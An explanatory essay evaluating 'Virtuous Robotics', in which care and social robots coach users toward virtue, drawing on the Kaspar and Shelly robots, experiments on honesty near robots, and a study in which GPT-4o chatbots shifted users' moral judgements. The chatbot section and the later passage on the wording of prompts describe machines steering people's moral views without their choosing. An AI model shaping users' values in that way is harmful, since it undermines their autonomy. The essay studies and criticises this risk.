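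Cappuccio explains the idea in *To the future*, an article from the University of New South Wales, where three of the five authors work. He says robots are not always intelligent enough to make the best ethical choice for people, but can help people make it by reminding, coaching or encouraging them. Robots can also act as a mirror, so that people notice what they are doing. Such a robot might ask the woman what she dislikes about the tablet, or whether she would like to tell her daughter herself, and would then accept her answer.

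Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues (2021), in *Robotics Aids for Character Building*, expect the benefits to come from practice. People who deal repeatedly with a robot in familiar situations could learn to notice their bad habits, manage anger or envy, and become honest or generous by inclination. They add that today's robots can help only if people choose self-improvement as their goal. This restriction matters because the woman may have wanted a robot to remind her about tablets, not to improve her character.

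### What the proposal claims and concedes

Cappuccio and his co-authors claim three advantages for their approach. The robot acts as an assistant, so it doesn't need to be a moral agent. Engineers can build such robots because the user does the mental work that would otherwise require the machine to make complex decisions. People also have a reason to want these robots, which would help them improve themselves and find fulfilment.

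The claim about moral agency is the strongest. An alarm clock doesn't value punctuality but can help someone become punctual, and a robot could likewise help someone become honest. The designer therefore avoids most of the dispute over whether machines can act for the right reasons. The claim about decision-making is more doubtful, because the robot still has to recognize when its help would be welcome. Experiments are needed to determine whether robots improve people.

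Cappuccio and colleagues still call the careful implementation of consequentialism and deontology "indispensable" in many circumstances, such as in autonomous vehicles, where it keeps the machine's behaviour in line with the law and widely shared moral intuitions. There is no time to coach a passenger when a car is about to crash. The same probably applies to care robots, since a robot that lifts patients or carries hot drinks must avoid hurting the patients whether or not it improves their character.

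Virtuous Robotics also differs from attempts to put virtue into the machine, such as the simulated agents that Stenseke trained to cooperate. Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, defends building virtuous robots, starting from the need for an internal mechanism to regulate their behavior. The two projects need different evidence, because a virtuous machine succeeds if it behaves well, while a robot meant to make its user virtuous succeeds only if the user behaves better, including when the robot is switched off.

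### Kaspar and Shelly

Kaspar is a child-sized humanoid robot for children with autism or learning difficulties, first built at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005. It says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when a child touches it gently. Velonaki says that Kaspar gives children something to play and experiment with while they learn social behaviour, and that it does not replace the therapist, the family or the school.

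The robot feels no pain, so its complaint is false if a child takes it literally. Adults say similar things on behalf of dolls, which most people would consider harmless. But a child who has trouble understanding other people's feelings may also have trouble recognizing the pretence. Someone should probably explain it to the child, which is another reason to keep the therapist involved.

Shelly is a robotic tortoise that discourages children from abusing it. Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018) designed it for several children to play with at once. It has lights and vibration sensors in its shell, and a head and limbs that wiggle. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, it pulls them in and stops playing. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* reports what happened when the team varied the length of the pause:

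| Time in the shell | Effect on the children |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | Abuse increased, because hiding was a reward in itself |
| 14 seconds | Abuse fell significantly compared with a Shelly that never hid |
| 28 seconds | Children got bored and left |

Shelly can do this just by detecting a blow and counting to 14, without understanding cruelty, which supports the claim that such robots are easy to build. But the children may have learned only that hitting Shelly stops the game. Jason Choi, one of the designers, told IEEE Spectrum that he believed they had also learned not to abuse other robots, though the team had not tested this.

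The children's effect on one another is more promising. Those who wanted to keep playing complained when somebody made Shelly hide, and children who had met Shelly before introduced it to others as a tortoise to pet, not hit. In both cases the children enforced a norm themselves. Choi also says that verbal warnings from earlier robots made children more curious and so encouraged further abuse. This raises doubts about Kaspar's "that hurts", although a remark in a therapy session may work differently from a warning in a public place.

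Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, gives a philosophical reason to doubt that children can show virtue toward Shelly. Virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works, and anyone who knows this realizes that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Cruelty does not require this wisdom, and someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot shows a cruel disposition even though the robot feels nothing, much as a hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder is still attempted murder. Sparrow makes an exception for a person who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal.

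Sparrow's argument does not rule out Virtuous Robotics, because he leaves open whether someone could become kind by practising on a robot. If so, petting Shelly would be practice for kindness rather than kindness itself. He points out that cruelty to robots would then presumably carry over to people too, so a robot that children liked to hit might do harm. His objection also has less force when the robot is only a go-between. If a robot encourages the woman to be honest with her daughter, she is being honest with a person who can benefit from it.

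### Honesty while a robot is watching

Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, tested whether people cheat less with a robot in the room. Sixty participants repeatedly saw two groups of dots for 1.25 seconds and had to choose the larger group. For 84 rounds they earned 10 cents for choosing one side and 1 cent for choosing the other, whichever answer was correct. They were told to be accurate, but they could make more money by lying.

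Participants did this alone, with an experimenter in the room, or with a robotic head that glanced around the room and sometimes at them. Neither the experimenter nor the robot could see the participant's screen. The researchers measured cheating with the index

CI = P(errors that paid more) − P(errors that paid less).

Honest mistakes should fall about equally on both sides, so a high index suggests cheating. The average was 0.286 for people alone, 0.199 for those with the robot and 0.201 for those with the experimenter. Over 84 rounds, the difference between the alone and robot groups amounts to about seven profitable errors, or roughly 66 cents.

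The effect may not be real. It barely reached statistical significance, and did so only when the researchers combined the robot and human groups and used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. Their analysis of accuracy found no significant difference between the three groups. Participants in the robot group also reported the least guilt afterwards, averaging 1.50 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.42 for those with the experimenter and 2.20 for those alone. Hoffman and colleagues expect people would eventually ignore a robot whose only purpose was to discourage cheating.

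Some of the same researchers then tried a more natural setting. In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016) left a tray of snacks with a "Reserved" sign in a student common area and counted who took one. They held three sessions with no observer, three with a person sitting nearby and three with a robot that had an expressive face.

| Observer | People who passed | People who looked | Snack-takers | Share of lookers | Share of passers-by |
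|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 308 | 106 | 9 | 8% | 3% |
| Human | 210 | 95 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Robot | 303 | 219 | 15 | 7% | 5% |

Forlizzi and colleagues found that, among people who looked, about the same share took snacks with the robot there as with no observer. But among everyone who passed, a larger share took snacks when the robot was there, because people who came to look at it also saw the food. A shop that used a robot to deter theft might have the same problem.

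However, 13 of the 15 people who took snacks in the robot sessions were in one session. In the other two, only 2 of the 117 people who looked took anything, about the same rate as with the human observer. People sometimes took a snack after seeing someone else do it, so one bold student could have affected the whole session. The researchers reported no significance tests because the numbers were too small.

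People's behavior around the robot is more informative. One student had a friend turn the robot around so he could take a cookie. Forlizzi and colleagues suggest that people felt watched by the robot but not judged by it, whereas a human observer could think badly of them. This would also explain the low guilt in the laboratory, though neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

Two of the researchers behind Virtuous Robotics also helped test a robot as an exam supervisor. In *Can a robot invigilator prevent cheating?*, Mubin, Cappuccio and colleagues (2020) divided 56 students into 14 groups of four and gave them an exam supervised by a NAO robot, a human or nobody. Explicit cheating was rare in every condition, so the study could hardly show whether the robot prevented it. Students talked significantly more under the robot's supervision. With so few groups, one or two talkative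 ones could have greatly affected this result, but it doesn't support the hope that a robot's presence alone will keep order.

All three experiments measured what people did near a robot, which is not enough to show that the robot affected their character. An honest person, for example, would leave the reserved snacks alone even when nobody is around. In a better test, people would live or work with a robot for some months, and researchers would then remove it and compare their conduct with that of people who never had one.

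A defender could correctly reply that good habits often begin as compliance, but someone still has to show that the habits outlast the supervision. Cappuccio and colleagues cite one encouraging study by Berardina De Carolis and others, in which children acquired recycling habits by playing with a robot. Sandoval thinks that human contact is the best way to cultivate virtue and that social robots are probably the next best, ahead of phone apps. UNSW gives little support for this ranking, mentioning only that he tried exercise and meditation apps on himself.

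### Chatbots that shift their users' morals

Stronger evidence that conversation with a machine can change moral judgement comes from chatbots, not robots. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on the language model GPT-4o, one that argued along deontological lines and one that argued along utilitarian lines. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again themselves, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

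The researchers estimated each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the best overall result, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, similar harm brings too little benefit, and both theories reject it. Write i for the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories disagree, and c for the share she rejects when they agree. The standard estimates are

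U = c − i and D = i / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 6 of 10 harmful acts when the theories disagree and 9 of 10 when they agree has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of about 0.86. A person who cares about results but is also reluctant to do harm can score high on both.

People moved toward their chatbot's moral theory. Right after the conversations, those who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than those who had talked to the utilitarian one, who scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which seems to understate the drop for the deontological group, but a substantial effect remained.

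A second experiment, with 274 Americans, found similar immediate shifts and included a control group that did not use a chatbot. The researchers also asked participants about 11 policies that the chatbots had not been built to discuss, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. They estimated that the rise in deontological inclination made people less willing to vote for each of them, but found no such effect from the rise in utilitarian inclination.

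These results have limitations. Participants discussed the same 20 dilemmas that the researchers used to measure the change, so some may have just remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot. Each chatbot also argued consistently for one theory, which a robot that asks open questions would not do. The researchers did not measure whether participants behaved differently afterwards.

Still, the study seriously challenges the view that leaving the decision with the user keeps the designer's morality out of it. Every participant made the final judgement independently, as the user would in Virtuous Robotics, but the chatbot's theory influenced it anyway. Earlier experiments had found that even a robot's clarifying questions could weaken people's sense that a norm applied. Cappuccio and colleagues would not be surprised, since they hold that designers always build values into technology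 and that this influence can be good. But a robot with the power to improve someone could also change her views in ways she would not have chosen.

### Who chooses the virtues?

Lyu and colleagues ask who decides which moral principles a language model should follow. Designers of virtuous robots face the same question about virtues. UNSW lists generosity, courage, honour, compassion and integrity as examples of universal virtues, and few people object to them in general. They are less helpful in a specific case, such as when a woman refuses a tablet. Honesty might lead her to tell her daughter, but if her daughter worries too much, consideration might lead her to say nothing. Courage could mean facing her illness or standing up to her family about it.

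The robot's wording could favour one of these without taking the decision away from her. It might say, "Your daughter would want to know", or "It's up to you who hears about this". Suppose 10,000 women a year face this choice, and 60% tell a relative after hearing the first sentence but 40% after the second. The first sentence would then lead to 2,000 more disclosures a year than the second, even though every woman had made up her own mind. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer could measure the real ones and would then know the effect of its wording.

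An open question such as "What would you like to do about this?" influences the user less but also gives her less help with moral choices, which is the purpose of the design. The most defensible solution is to let her choose what she wants to work on, as people do when they ask a friend to stop them from smoking. Cappuccio mentions smoking, alcohol and diet as areas where virtuous robots could help. In these cases the user has usually picked the goal herself, so the robot isn't promoting somebody else's idea of a good life. If a daughter sets up the robot so that her mother becomes "more open with the family", the daughter has picked the goal instead.

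### What the user can't take over

Before the robot can leave the decision with the user, someone has to decide that the user is the mother and not the daughter. That choice follows from a rule that a competent adult controls information about her own health. Virtuous Robotics does not include this rule, so the designer has to add it, which makes the design partly deontological.

The robot must also judge when to speak. Shelly's cue is a blow to the shell, which a cheap sensor can detect. A robot that helps someone with honesty or patience would have to pick out the right moments from ordinary conversation. Suppose it hears 200 remarks a day and could usefully ask a question after two of them. If it recognizes 90% of the useful moments and wrongly reacts to 5% of the other remarks, it will interrupt about 12 times a day, and about 10 of those times will be misplaced. Most people would soon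 switch it off. The claim that these robots need no complex decision-making is therefore reasonable for simple cues, such as a blow or a scheduled dose, but not for moral coaching in general.

Some users cannot make the moral decision themselves. Choi's team observed that most children between two and four did not clearly understand that hitting Shelly was wrong until their parents told them to stop. Shelly can train such children, but it cannot leave them a moral choice they don't yet understand. Dementia creates a harder problem, because asking the man who expects his dead wife home whether he wants to hear the truth would reveal that something is wrong. Whoever designs or supervises the robot has to make that decision for him.

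Many people are somewhere between fully able and unable to decide for themselves. The woman may be able to make a sound decision to refuse a tablet in the morning but be confused by evening, so a robot that always accepted her answer would sometimes follow a decision she wasn't fit to make. Testing her memory before accepting each refusal would be insulting. A nurse could assess her from time to time and tell the robot which decisions to leave with her, but the robot would still have to notice a sudden change between visits.

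An emergency leaves the user no time to reflect, and sometimes no ability to. If the woman's face droops and her speech becomes slurred, the robot should call an ambulance, not ask what a courageous person would do. To let her keep some control, the robot could ask her in advance whom it may contact if she can't speak, and what it may tell them. Asking in advance suits Virtuous Robotics well because it gives her time to think. But it works only for emergencies she has imagined, so the robot needs a default for the others.

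The proposal can also make life harder for the user. People often get a care robot because they are ill or tired, and a robot that asks them to reflect on the morality of each missed tablet gives them more to do. The woman would do most of the judging and deciding, and perhaps bear all of the responsibility. If she had a stroke after the robot had timed its reminders badly for weeks, the manufacturer could point out that she had made every choice herself. This would be unfair, because the manufacturer chose when the robot spoke, what it said and which decisions it left to her. It should be held responsible for those choices even if she was the one who refused the tablets.

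But in the ordinary version of the medication case, leaving the decision with the user works fairly well. One missed blood pressure tablet is rarely urgent, the woman understands her situation, and she has clearly said what she wants. The robot could ask her once, in private, whether something about the tablet bothered her, and offer to help her raise it with her doctor. It could tell the daughter from the start that it will not report missed doses without her mother's agreement, so that its silence does not mislead her. The daughter would then have to ask her mother if she wanted to know about the tablets.
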